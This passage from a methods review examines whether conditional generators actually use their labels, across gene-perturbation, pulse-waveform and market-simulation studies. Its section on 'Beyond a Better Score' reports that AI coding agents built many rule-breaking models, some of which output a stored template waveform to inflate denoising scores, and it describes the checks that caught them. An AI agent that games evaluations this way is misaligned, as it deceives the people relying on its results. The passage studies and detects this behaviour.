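The same trade-off makes a model trained on few examples shrink towards the template. If S is 1 and both noise terms are 4, the template has an error of 5 and the second measurement has an error of 8. The best mixture gives the measurement a weight of 0.2 and has an error of 4.8. Whenever V_q is larger than S, the template has a lower error than a real repetition of the experiment.

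Huang and colleagues tried such mixtures on K562 data for 490 perturbed genes. They used the average over all 490 as the template, and took the second measurement and the data for scoring from separate cells. Top-20 recall is the share of the 20 most affected genes that are also in the prediction's top 20.

| Weight of the second measurement | Squared error | Correlation | Top-20 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
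| 0 (template) | 0.009975 | −0.026 | 0.077 |
| 0.1 | 0.009839 | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| 0.2 | 0.009777 | 0.052 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.010040 | 0.084 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0.011966 | 0.095 | 0.136 |

A parabola through the squared errors is lowest at a weight of about 0.23. If the formula held exactly, the noise in the second measurement would be 3.3 times the specific response. Huang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion because the measurements share control cells and the template is an estimate, which adds terms to the formula.

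Correlation and recall kept improving up to a weight of 1, but a repeated measurement does not always score better than a template on these metrics. In these data, the template was almost uncorrelated with individual responses. Where the shared response is strong, a template can score higher than a noisy repetition on correlation too, as one did in a comparison with repeat brain scans.

### The reply on calibrated metrics

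In October 2025, largely the same group extended its case in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025), which examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets. They call a metric well calibrated if it separates positive from negative controls. Squared error and Pearson delta often failed to separate them, while weighted and rank-based metrics did so consistently. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the average, the control profile and linear baselines. For pairs of perturbations, they beat the additive baseline in some cases.

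The study introduces a positive control called the interpolated duplicate, which is a mixture of a duplicate and an average. As the calculation above shows, the mixture keeps information about the specific response while avoiding most of the duplicate's noise, so with a suitable weight it has a lower expected squared error than the duplicate or the average alone.

The study also introduces the dynamic range fraction, a number for how well a metric is calibrated. The simplest fraction of this kind divides the gap between the controls by the gap between the negative control and a perfect score:

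(positive control − negative control) / (perfect score − negative control)

In the K562 table, with the template as the negative control and the second measurement as the positive control, this gives 0.12 for correlation, 0.06 for top-20 recall and −0.20 for squared error. The negative value means that the template scores better than the second measurement on squared error. Using the mixture with a weight of 0.2 as the positive control raises the squared-error value to 0.02, which puts the controls in the right order but still barely separates the informative prediction from the uninformative one.

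Most of the researchers behind *Diversity by Design* work at Shift Bioscience, a company that presents the new result as evidence that such models can help find drug targets. The company's interest in the result is a reason to want confirmation from other groups, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

A month later, two researchers from the original benchmark, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, discussed the proposals in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions* (2025). They accept that systematic effects raise the average's Pearson delta, but object that it is unclear what a good baseline would be when the average perturbed cell is the reference. They also object that centroid accuracy depends on how similar the perturbations are, and that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all negative examples.

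### Predictions that beat the average

Later benchmarks give some support to models that use the label, though not mainly to deep ones. Huang and colleagues compare every prediction with the average of its own training perturbations. Their main score counts how many of the 100 genes with the strongest measured response are predicted to change in the right direction, up or down.

| Data | Training average | Kernel ridge | Gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
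|---|---|---|---|
| RPE1 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 (1.5 to 3.2) |
| K562 | 64.4% | 64.3% | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.1) |
| Norman, single genes | 77.0% | 78.4% | 1.4 (−1.3 to 4.4) |

Kernel ridge, a classical regression method, here predicts from a representation of the perturbed gene's protein. It scores 81.7 per cent on RPE1, compared with 79.4 per cent for a prediction made without the label. That gain is small but reliable. There is no gain in K562, and the gain in Norman is uncertain.

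The gain on RPE1 grew from 0.01 points with 87 training genes to 2.38 with 871. Huang and colleagues attribute this to coverage (how close the training genes come to each test gene in the protein representation) rather than to the number of training genes. Their experiment increased both together, so it can't separate their effects.

The one neural network in the comparison gained nothing on RPE1. Its outputs differed from the training average only about 1 per cent as much as the real responses did. When the researchers removed one of its training penalties, these differences correlated with the real ones at 0.20 but were only about 0.5 per cent as large, which corresponds to a β of about 0.001. The correlation would show that this network uses its label, although the effect is far too small to matter. Huang and colleagues attribute the small size to a constraint built into the network, so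 the result is weak evidence about other deep models.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods, including GEARS and the training average, on six datasets. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did best overall with features from the Gene Ontology and second best with representations from scFoundation. So a good description of the perturbed gene helped, and a simple predictor could use it. However, the study did not tune the methods, which may have hurt the more complex models more.

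The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest with more than 300 final entries, did not settle the dispute. In Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the organisers were cautious about whether prediction models now consistently outperform simpler methods. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), a simple model first described in 1970 led the leaderboard for a while and finished 15th.

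The choice of data can also favour predictions that ignore the label. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen used a majority vote for each gene to predict categories, such as whether the gene's expression goes up or down. The vote was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

### Using the label and still losing to the average

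Squared error can also rank a model below the average perturbed cell when the model follows its label closely. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) trained a model that combines scGPT with a second network, STATE, on simulated cells with 128 genes. Its centroid accuracy was 0.962, so it almost always distinguished the right perturbation from the others. But its root mean squared error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for the average perturbed cell.

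This is the opposite of template collapse. The model's squared error was about twice that of predicting the average, so its predicted deviations must have been at least about as large as the real ones, unless they pointed the wrong way overall. Shrinking the predictions towards the average would have reduced the squared error.

The study also traced each prediction back through the network to measure how much each input contributed. Across perturbations, the share from the perturbation input had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction quality, or 0.666 after allowing for the size and spread of the predicted response. The model therefore tended to predict better where it relied more on its label. This is only an association, since a strong perturbation may be both easier to predict and more prominent in the network. The model had also trained on the simulated setting.

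### Which claims conflict

Much of the dispute disappears once each result stands next to its task, baseline and metric.

| Study | Task | Baseline | Metric | Deep models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Pairs | Sum of single effects | Distance, Pearson delta | Worse |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | Unseen genes | Average, linear model | Distance | No consistent gain |
| Viñas Torné and colleagues | Unseen genes | Average | Pearson delta | Worse |
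| Viñas Torné and colleagues | Unseen genes | Average | Centroid accuracy | Barely better |
| Mejia and colleagues | Pairs | Average | Weighted R² | Much better after retraining |
| Miller and colleagues | Both | Average, control, linear model | Weighted and rank-based | Better |

Nobody disputes that predicting the average perturbed cell scores well on squared error and Pearson delta. The groups differ over the reason, but their explanations are compatible. Squared error favours predictions close to the average, and many models trained on squared error learned to make such predictions. A better metric can reveal a small effect of the label that the old metrics hid, but not in the predictions that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found to be constant across perturbations.

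*Systema* describes squared error as more robust because it is insensitive to the choice of control cells, while *Diversity by Design* describes it as misleading because it favours the average when the data are noisy. These descriptions concern different faults, so they do not conflict.

The 2025 papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since a linear model that uses the label is not an "uninformative" baseline. They do conflict on unseen genes, where Miller and colleagues report that deep models also beat linear ones, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found no consistent advantage. The metrics differ, so these results can both be correct. But centroid accuracy, much like rank-based metrics, compares a prediction with many perturbations, and Viñas Torné and colleagues found a small gain on it. The random forest's success also suggests that a model need not be deep to beat the average.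 A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out", which seems fair for unseen genes. For pairs, the evidence still generally favours the additive baseline, with exceptions.

### Testing a metric before a model

A metric can't be trusted to rank models if it misranks predictions whose relative quality is already known. The technical duplicate should rank above the average perturbed cell, but ordinary squared error did not rank them that way in the Replogle data.

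Huang and colleagues add a gene-permutation screen. They take a second measurement and shuffle its values among the genes, so that the amounts of change stay the same but belong to the wrong genes. A metric for gene-specific predictions should then give a worse score, and correlation, squared error and top-20 recall all did. The energy and Wasserstein distances between the overall distributions of values did not change, because they don't depend on which gene a value belongs to. A model could score perfectly on them even if it assigned every value to the wrong gene. The result does not apply to versions of these distances that compare whole cells, because those versions keep each value matched to its gene.

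Panagopoulos and colleagues found a fault in how models are evaluated when they return a single profile instead of many cells. Evaluation software often copies this profile once for each real cell, then uses a rank test against the control cells to decide which genes the model predicts will change. The copies add no information, but the test treats them as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is 7.62 times as large as with one copy. A statistic of 0.5, which is far from significant, becomes 3.8, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

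Across 621 million combinations of perturbation and gene, 67 per cent of the predicted changes counted as significant. This distorted precision, the share of genes predicted to change that really do. Switching from a list of 50 genes to the longest list changed which method had the best precision in 87 per cent of comparisons, but changed the best method on each of the other metrics in at most a third. A suitable check is to score the same profile with different numbers of copies, which should not change the result.

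Passing such checks doesn't make a metric relevant. The weighted scores detect changes in the most affected genes, which suits a search for a gene's main targets but not a search for side effects elsewhere. *PerturBench* (Wu, Wershof and colleagues, 2025) recommends using rank metrics alongside squared error, not in place of it. The simulated model with a centroid accuracy of 0.962 shows why both are needed, since its predictions identified the perturbation but got the size of the response badly wrong.

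With 13 metrics to choose from, a developer can probably find one that favours a given model. Calibration prevents this only if researchers choose the metric using only the controls, before they see how any model scores on it.

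## Reading the controls together and finding the cause of a failure

Three scores from the same model can often show whether a generator uses its labels, though no single score can. The table gives the expected matched correlations for seven equally common labels, with a ρ of 0.6 and no noise. In the last column every item gets the same label, which is right for one item in seven.

| β | True labels | Wrong labels | One label for all |
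|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 0.3 | 0.903 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.657 |

The table has to be read row by row, because the evidence that a model uses its labels is how much its score drops when the labels change. The last column alone can't distinguish a template, which scores 0.775, from a model with a β of 0.3, which scores 0.774. But the template's score stays the same when its labels change, while the model's drops by 0.151 with wrong labels and by 0.129 with one label for all. With a β of 1, the drops are 0.400 and 0.343.

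These values assume that the specific parts of the seven labels are uncorrelated. If they cancel exactly, the wrong-label scores in the lower two rows fall to 0.727 and 0.533. This widens the gaps but does not change the interpretation.

The scores also give a rough estimate of β. Let M be the score with true labels and W the score with wrong ones. Let c be the average correlation between real items with different labels, and q the correlation between two real measurements of the same label. Then

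β ≈ (M/W − 1) · c / (q − c)

In the middle row, M/W is 1.2, c is 0.6 and q is 1, which gives an estimate of 0.3. Noise lowers M and W by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio. The estimate becomes unstable when q is close to c, because the real data then differ little between labels.

### From the gap to a verdict

A full test takes seven steps:

1. Choose the metric before seeing any model's score, and check that a second real measurement beats the template on it.
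2. Generate with true and wrong labels from the same random numbers, and take the difference in score for each test item.
3. Average the differences within each independent unit, such as a person, and resample the units to get a 95 per cent interval for the mean gap.
4. Decide in advance which gap would be too small to matter. For someone who needs a β of at least 0.3, the threshold in the table above is 0.15.
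5. Compare the interval with zero and with the threshold.
6. Repeat the test with wrong labels from the same scanner, batch or other level of a suspected confounder.
7. Compare the score with true labels with the template's score.

If the whole interval lies above the threshold, the model uses its labels enough for the purpose. If the whole interval lies between zero and the threshold, the model uses them weakly. An interval that includes both zero and the threshold is inconclusive. A gap that disappears in step 6 came from the confounder. A model with a clear gap can still score below the template in step 7 if its differences between labels are too large or too noisy.

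For a claim about new labels, the units to resample are the labels themselves, and seven of them support only a cautious conclusion.

Detecting a true gap Δ four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level takes about 8(s/Δ)² units, where s is the standard deviation of the units' differences. If s is 0.3, a gap of 0.15 needs about 32 units and a gap of 0.05 needs nearly 290.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes four verdicts for such tests: supported, unsupported, unresolved and not evaluated. "Unresolved" means that the experiment can't distinguish the possible explanations. Alzahrani stresses that it is not a weak form of "supported", and it is not a weak form of "unsupported" either. In Zare's EEG benchmark, the failed shuffling test on telling two types of dementia apart is unresolved in this sense.

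A report that lets readers check the verdict needs only a few lines:

- the scores with true labels, wrong labels and one label for all, with intervals
- the template's score, the correlation between real items and the score of a repeat measurement
- the number of labels, of independent units and of draws per output, and any guidance weight
- how the wrong labels were chosen, and the gap within levels of each known confounder
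- the smallest gap that the test could have detected

### Four reasons for finding no gap

A missing gap may be the generator's fault, but it has at least three other possible explanations, each with its own test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The metric cannot show the difference | Score outputs that contain a known amount of label signal | The score hardly moves |
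| The data hold no label signal | Look for the signal with several methods that can find a planted one | All of them fail on the real data |
| The generator ignores a signal that is there | Give a simple method the same data | The simple method beats the template, but the generator's output does not follow the label |
| The sample is too small | Plant a signal in a test of the same size | The test often misses it, and the interval is wide |

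One can plant a signal by mixing the template with a second real measurement of each label, as in the K562 gene-perturbation example. The test's detection limit is the smallest weight on the second measurement at which the test can reliably distinguish the mixture from the template. This limit is on roughly the same scale as β, so if it is 0.5, a generator with a β of 0.3 will look as if it doesn't use its labels.

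Researchers use such positive controls elsewhere. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) measures how closely the internal representations of medical models agree. It first checks that its measure can detect a shared structure of known strength added to synthetic representations, and only then interprets a lack of agreement between the medical models.

A positive control can share an error with the system it checks. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a diffusion model that alters one feature of a skin image, such as its pigment network, and control networks that should react to the change. The same network supplied the labels for both the diffusion model and the controls, so a mistake in that network could have made the two agree even when the feature was absent. When the researchers took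 the control labels from a separately trained network, three of the four features still passed.

The absence of a signal is the hardest cause to establish. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. Data encode a property if they share any information with it. The property is decodable if some method from a stated family can recover it to a stated accuracy. A model uses the property if changing the property changes the model's output. The paper proves that a property can be encoded without being decodable, and decodable without being used.

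A model may also use a label that a decoder fails to find. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on language models in which three decoding methods all failed to read the answer from the internal state. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, vectors taken from that state still steered the output. The failure can also come from the decoder itself. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a decoder failed to find an expected representation in a language model, but a follow-up showed that the decoder's design made it insensitive to which label was which. The researchers therefore did not treat the failure as evidence that the representation was absent.

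### Pulse waveforms from a face camera

Ben Ahmed's study of pulse waveforms, cited earlier as an example of the template's score, reaches this conclusion of absence. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, so an ordinary camera can follow the pulse in a person's face. The study tests whether a network, given one beat of this camera signal as its condition, can produce the waveform that a contact sensor would record. The shape of that waveform differs between people and carries signs of stiff arteries.

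The study includes 153 people, 27 of them for testing, and 16 network designs. Of the 15 designs that produce waveforms, 13 had a lower matched correlation than the template's 0.770. The other two worked directly from the camera's colour values and scored 0.903 and 0.850. But their outputs for different people correlated with one another at 0.996 and 0.9999, compared with 0.601 for real waveforms, so both models returned almost the same waveform for everyone.

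Its score is in fact too high for such uniform outputs. Let a be the average correlation among the outputs and c the average among the real waveforms, in both cases counting each item's correlation of 1 with itself. Splitting every standardised waveform into the group average and a deviation from it shows that

matched correlation ≤ √(a·c) + √((1 − a)(1 − c))

The first term is the most that the averages can contribute, and the second is the most that the deviations can. For 27 people, the published figures give a limit of 0.82 for the model that scored 0.903, and 0.79 for the one that scored 0.850. Both scores exceed their limits, so they must come from different people than the 0.601, or from waveforms that were averaged or prepared differently. The template's 0.770 may also be the wrong baseline for them.

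The study has better evidence of collapse in one of its other models, whose outputs correlated with one another at only 0.808. For each person, Ben Ahmed calculated the ratio of the second harmonic's strength to the first's, which is related to arterial stiffness. The ratio's standard deviation across people was 0.122 in the real waveforms and 0.022 in the model's outputs, and the predicted ratios had almost no correlation with the true ones. Noise can lower the correlation between outputs, but it can't explain ratios that vary too little and barely track the true values.

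#### Replacing the camera signal

To see whether a model reads its input, Ben Ahmed gave a third model three kinds of signal:

| Input | Matched correlation |
|---|---|
| Real camera signal | 0.7183 |
| The same signal shuffled in time | 0.7178 |
| White noise | 0.541 |

Shuffling the signal's values in time hardly changed the score, so their order seems to contribute nothing to it. Ben Ahmed concludes that the model responds to the distribution of the values. The large drop with white noise fits this conclusion, though a network may also fail on white noise because it is an unfamiliar input.

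Neither replacement tests whether the output fits the person. Shuffling in time keeps each person's own values, so it preserves anything individual in their level or spread. A control for this would swap signals between people. It would give the model one person's real beat and score the output against another person's waveform, so every input would be natural and only the pairing would be wrong.

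The significance test is also unsuited to the data. The real signal beat white noise for 18 of the 27 people, and Ben Ahmed reports a p-value of 0.150 from a Mann–Whitney test. That test assumes the two sets of scores come from different people, but the same 27 people are in both. A paired test removes the differences between people and usually has more power. The simplest paired test, which only counts wins, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.12 for 18 out of 27. A signed-rank test would also use the size of each difference, but it needs the individual scores. The comparison with noise is therefore unresolved.

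#### Contrastive training at chance

The study's main argument for absence comes from the sixteenth design, which uses contrastive training and produces no waveforms. This training teaches a network to give similar representations to beats from the same person and different ones to beats from different people. Each batch had 128 beats, eight from each of 16 people, so each beat was compared with 127 others. If a beat's representation is equally similar to all 127, the loss is log 127, or 4.844. In all six variants, the loss reached this value within five epochs (passes through the training data) and stayed there.

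Ben Ahmed calls this the strongest available evidence that the networks tested can't extract anything specific to an individual from a single beat. The abstract makes the stronger claim that consumer cameras "cannot encode individual arterial morphology".

The loss can't support the stronger claim. For the ordinary contrastive loss L, with one match and K non-matching examples, *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021) gives the relation

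information ≥ log(K + 1) − L

When the loss is at chance, the right-hand side is zero, and the formula gives only a lower bound of zero on the information, which always holds. A high loss therefore can't prove that information is absent, although a low loss can prove that it is present.

The flat curve could also have another cause. The study presents these as training curves, and a large network can often memorise even random labels. Even if the camera signal contained nothing that distinguished one person from another, the training loss might still fall through memorisation while the loss on new people stayed at chance. A training loss that stays exactly at chance may mean that the network gave every beat the same representation and stopped learning, or that it was too small or too strongly regularised to memorise.

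A positive control would help find the cause. Repeating the training on the contact recordings, where people's waveforms clearly differ, should lower the loss. Gradually adding noise to those recordings and reducing their time resolution to the camera's would then show how much individual signal the method needs. Ben Ahmed does not report such a control.

#### Evidence that some individual signal survives

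In *Biometric Authentication Based on Enhanced Remote Photoplethysmography Signal Morphology*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) recognised people from the pulse in face videos. To hide the face, they reduced each frame to 36 averaged patches and scrambled their positions. One of their three datasets, UBFC-rPPG, has one-minute videos of 42 people, who are also in Ben Ahmed's data.

When Sun and colleagues trained on these videos alone, training did not converge. When they also trained part of the network on contact recordings from 195 other people, the system recognised the 42 people with an AUC of 100 per cent from 20 heartbeats and 99.99 per cent from five. The failure to converge therefore does not show that the videos lacked individual information, and the researchers suspect that the dataset was too small.

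Ben Ahmed replies that Sun and colleagues' network combines several beats, and that recognising a person takes only a small consistent difference, while reconstructing a waveform takes all of its detail. The second point is sound, but it does not explain why the contrastive training test stayed at chance, because that test also measures recognition. On the first point, the network predicts an identity for each beat and then averages the predictions. Averaging uninformative predictions would not make them informative, so single beats probably carried some information. However, the beats were not fully isolated, because an earlier part of the network derives the pulse from ten seconds of video.

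Some of that information may not come from the pulse. On UBFC-rPPG, the training and test beats come from the same video, so lighting or skin colour could help. Standard face-recognition software still reached an AUC of 61 per cent on these videos, when it should have reached only 50 per cent if the scrambling had removed every other cue. A harder test used 100 people filmed before and after exercise. The AUC across the two recordings was 98.10 per cent, which makes lighting a less likely explanation but leaves skin colour possible.

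*Camera Based Recovery of Cardiovascular Signals From Unconstrained Face Videos* (2023) describes another system, which extracts individual pulses. Its developers say the pulses are detailed enough to help re-identify people. They tested the system on UBFC-Phys, which is also among Ben Ahmed's datasets.

There are physical reasons to expect a weak signal. The camera mostly records the smallest blood vessels, where the pulse is already smoothed. At 30 frames a second, the small notch in the waveform that reflects the arteries' elasticity lasts only one to three frames. The evidence supports the claim that these 15 models failed to reconstruct individual waveforms, but Ben Ahmed acknowledges that it is unknown whether the individual shape is absent from the light leaving the skin or present but too weak to extract.

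### A market generator that loses its label

The opposite diagnosis is that the signal is present but the generator loses it. This is easier to prove, because detecting the signal once is enough to show that it is there. Alzahrani audited an automated investment system in a simulated market that switches between bull markets, stagnation and crises. A diffusion model receives the state of the market as its label and generates possible returns for ten assets. An optimiser then chooses a portfolio.

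Since the simulator records the true state, Alzahrani could measure how much of its effect the generator reproduces. Let Δ be the true difference between the assets' mean returns in a bull market and in a crisis, and Δ̂ the difference in the generated returns. Mean-gap retention is

‖Δ̂‖₁ / ‖Δ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values over the assets. The true difference was 313 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) and the generated one was 90, a retention of 29 per cent. Resampling past returns from the same state of the market, with no neural network at all, retained 101 per cent. The history therefore contained the signal, and the generator lost most of it.

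Resampling has an advantage here because returns in the simulation follow a fixed distribution within each state. It might do much worse in a real market. That weakens any claim that resampling is the better generator, but not the diagnosis, which requires only that one method find the signal in the same data.

For an output of the form m + β·s_c, retention equals β, so it is the most direct measure of label use in these studies. But it ignores direction. In one version of the generator, retention was 47 per cent and the cosine between the generated and true differences was 0.59, so about 28 per cent of the true difference was present in the right direction. Retention should be reported with this cosine.

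The audit also shows how a faulty generator can hide the value of other parts of a system. The investor normally estimates the state of the market, and often misses crises. Giving the generator the true state instead changed the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by its volatility, by only 0.041 ± 0.153. A generator that largely ignores its label would produce the same result however valuable the information was, so Alzahrani records the value of better state estimates as unresolved. When the optimiser received resampled history in place of the generator's output, the ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141.

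### Models that substitute a learned waveform

Template collapse usually arises by accident in training. It can also result from a search for high scores, especially when AI agents design and test hundreds of models without supervision. In *Beyond a Better Score*, Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues (2026) had agents (Claude Code, Codex and several versions of their own system, Siderius) build models to remove noise from a dark-matter detector's recordings. Each training example pairs a noisy recording, which serves as the condition, with the sine wave that physicists had injected into the detector.

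The agents proposed 1,056 models, of which 856 completed the evaluation. On review, 733 of those broke the rules of the task, and only 78 were valid. The highest-scoring invalid model reached 15.6 on a logarithmic signal-to-noise scale, while the true injected signal scores 9.8 in the same frequency band. A score higher than the true signal's is a good reason to inspect a model, but it doesn't prove a violation.

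Simple checks on the outputs missed most of these cases. They required at least 25 distinct values, a minimum amount of variation and no single value in more than 95 per cent of the samples. Of the 733 models, 616 passed. The checks detect a flat output, but they miss a stored sine wave, which varies within each output and stays the same for different inputs.

#### The check on 200 natural inputs

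Ma and colleagues tested for that by giving a finished model 200 windows from eight real detector recordings. They chose the windows before running any model, so nobody could pick inputs that favoured a particular verdict. For outputs z₁ to z_n, each with its own mean subtracted, they computed the shared-waveform energy

C = ‖(1/n)·Σ z_i‖² / ((1/n)·Σ ‖z_i‖²)

C is the energy of the average output divided by the average energy of an output. It is 1 if all outputs are identical and about 1/n if they are unrelated, because unrelated outputs cancel out in the average. For 200 windows, 1/n is 0.005. If the outputs are equally strong, C equals (1 + (n − 1)·r)/n, where r is the cross-item correlation, so C is close to r when there are many outputs.

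The raw recordings had a C of 0.0053, so they had almost nothing in common. Seven models suspected of replacing the signal with a learned waveform turned these unrelated inputs into outputs with a C between 0.812 and 0.924, and experts confirmed the substitution. An eighth suspected model had a C of 0.0355 and was cleared. Across all runs, reviewers confirmed learned templates in 98 models, 84 of them from a single run of Siderius.

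Similar outputs can be correct if the inputs contain the same signal, which is why comparing the outputs with the raw inputs matters. Natural inputs are used because a working model may behave oddly on zeros or white noise. Even then, outputs can be similar for reasons other than the model ignoring its labels. One model's C fell from 0.365 to 0.076 when the researchers cut 1,000 samples from each end, because the shared structure came mostly from how the network handles the edges of a window. The researchers also exclude outputs that are constantly zero, since these have no shape to compare.

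A model can have a low C without recovering the signal. For example, it could estimate the input's frequency and then output a sine wave of that frequency with a fixed strength and starting point. Its outputs would differ between frequencies, although it had invented everything but the frequency. The researchers therefore also halve the input or reverse its sign. One simple linear network responded correctly to both changes. Its output was 0.502 times as strong when the input was halved, and almost exactly reversed when the input was reversed. Another network normalised its output to a fixed strength, so halving the input did not make the output weaker.

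The check's false alarm rate is unknown. The 200 windows have no clean signals for comparison and differ from the training data, so they can't be used to measure accuracy. The researchers also refined their review rules on the same models they then judged, and have not yet validated the rules on new models.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If the metric is the problem, changing the generator is premature. A residual or weighted score may reveal label use that the original metric missed. The exception is a metric that is also the training loss. The gene-perturbation model GEARS was trained with squared error, and replacing that loss improved the model.

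If the data contain no label signal, changing the loss cannot add one. Ben Ahmed tried penalising the model for giving different people similar waveforms. This lowered the cross-item correlation from 0.960 to 0.892, but accuracy fell by 10.7 per cent, so the penalty added the wrong differences. Only better measurements can fix the problem. For the pulse, Ben Ahmed suggests using near-infrared light, which reaches deeper vessels, or aiming a camera at an artery close to the surface. Averaging many beats may also help if a person's waveform is stable.

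When a generator ignores a signal that exists, it makes sense to change the training, for example by adding a loss that penalises mismatched pairs of label and example. The cause may also be more specific. In Alzahrani's generator, retention rose from 19 per cent with 20 denoising steps to 30 per cent with 50 and 76 per cent with 100. Crises made up only about 5 per cent of days, and showing them to the model 15 times as often raised retention from 30 to 53 per cent. A special loss term for extreme returns was another possible cause, but not the main one, because retention was still 29 per cent without it.

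Such repairs can make the differences between labels too large. A version that addressed both the steps and the rarity of crises raised retention from 47 to 186 per cent. The difference then had almost the right direction, with a cosine of 0.97, but was about twice its true size, and the error in the mean returns grew. The change in the Sharpe ratio, 0.075 ± 0.174, was too uncertain to show any benefit. Guidance with a large weight can also exaggerate the differences, so their size needs checking after every repair.

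The remedy for a small sample depends on whether it is the training or the test sample. Having too few training examples per label pushes a model towards the template, and related data from elsewhere can help, as the contact recordings did for Sun and colleagues. If there are too few test units, the result is inconclusive however the model behaves. More recordings of the same people narrow the interval only a little, because the differences between people remain, so it is better to test more people or, for a claim about new labels, more labels.
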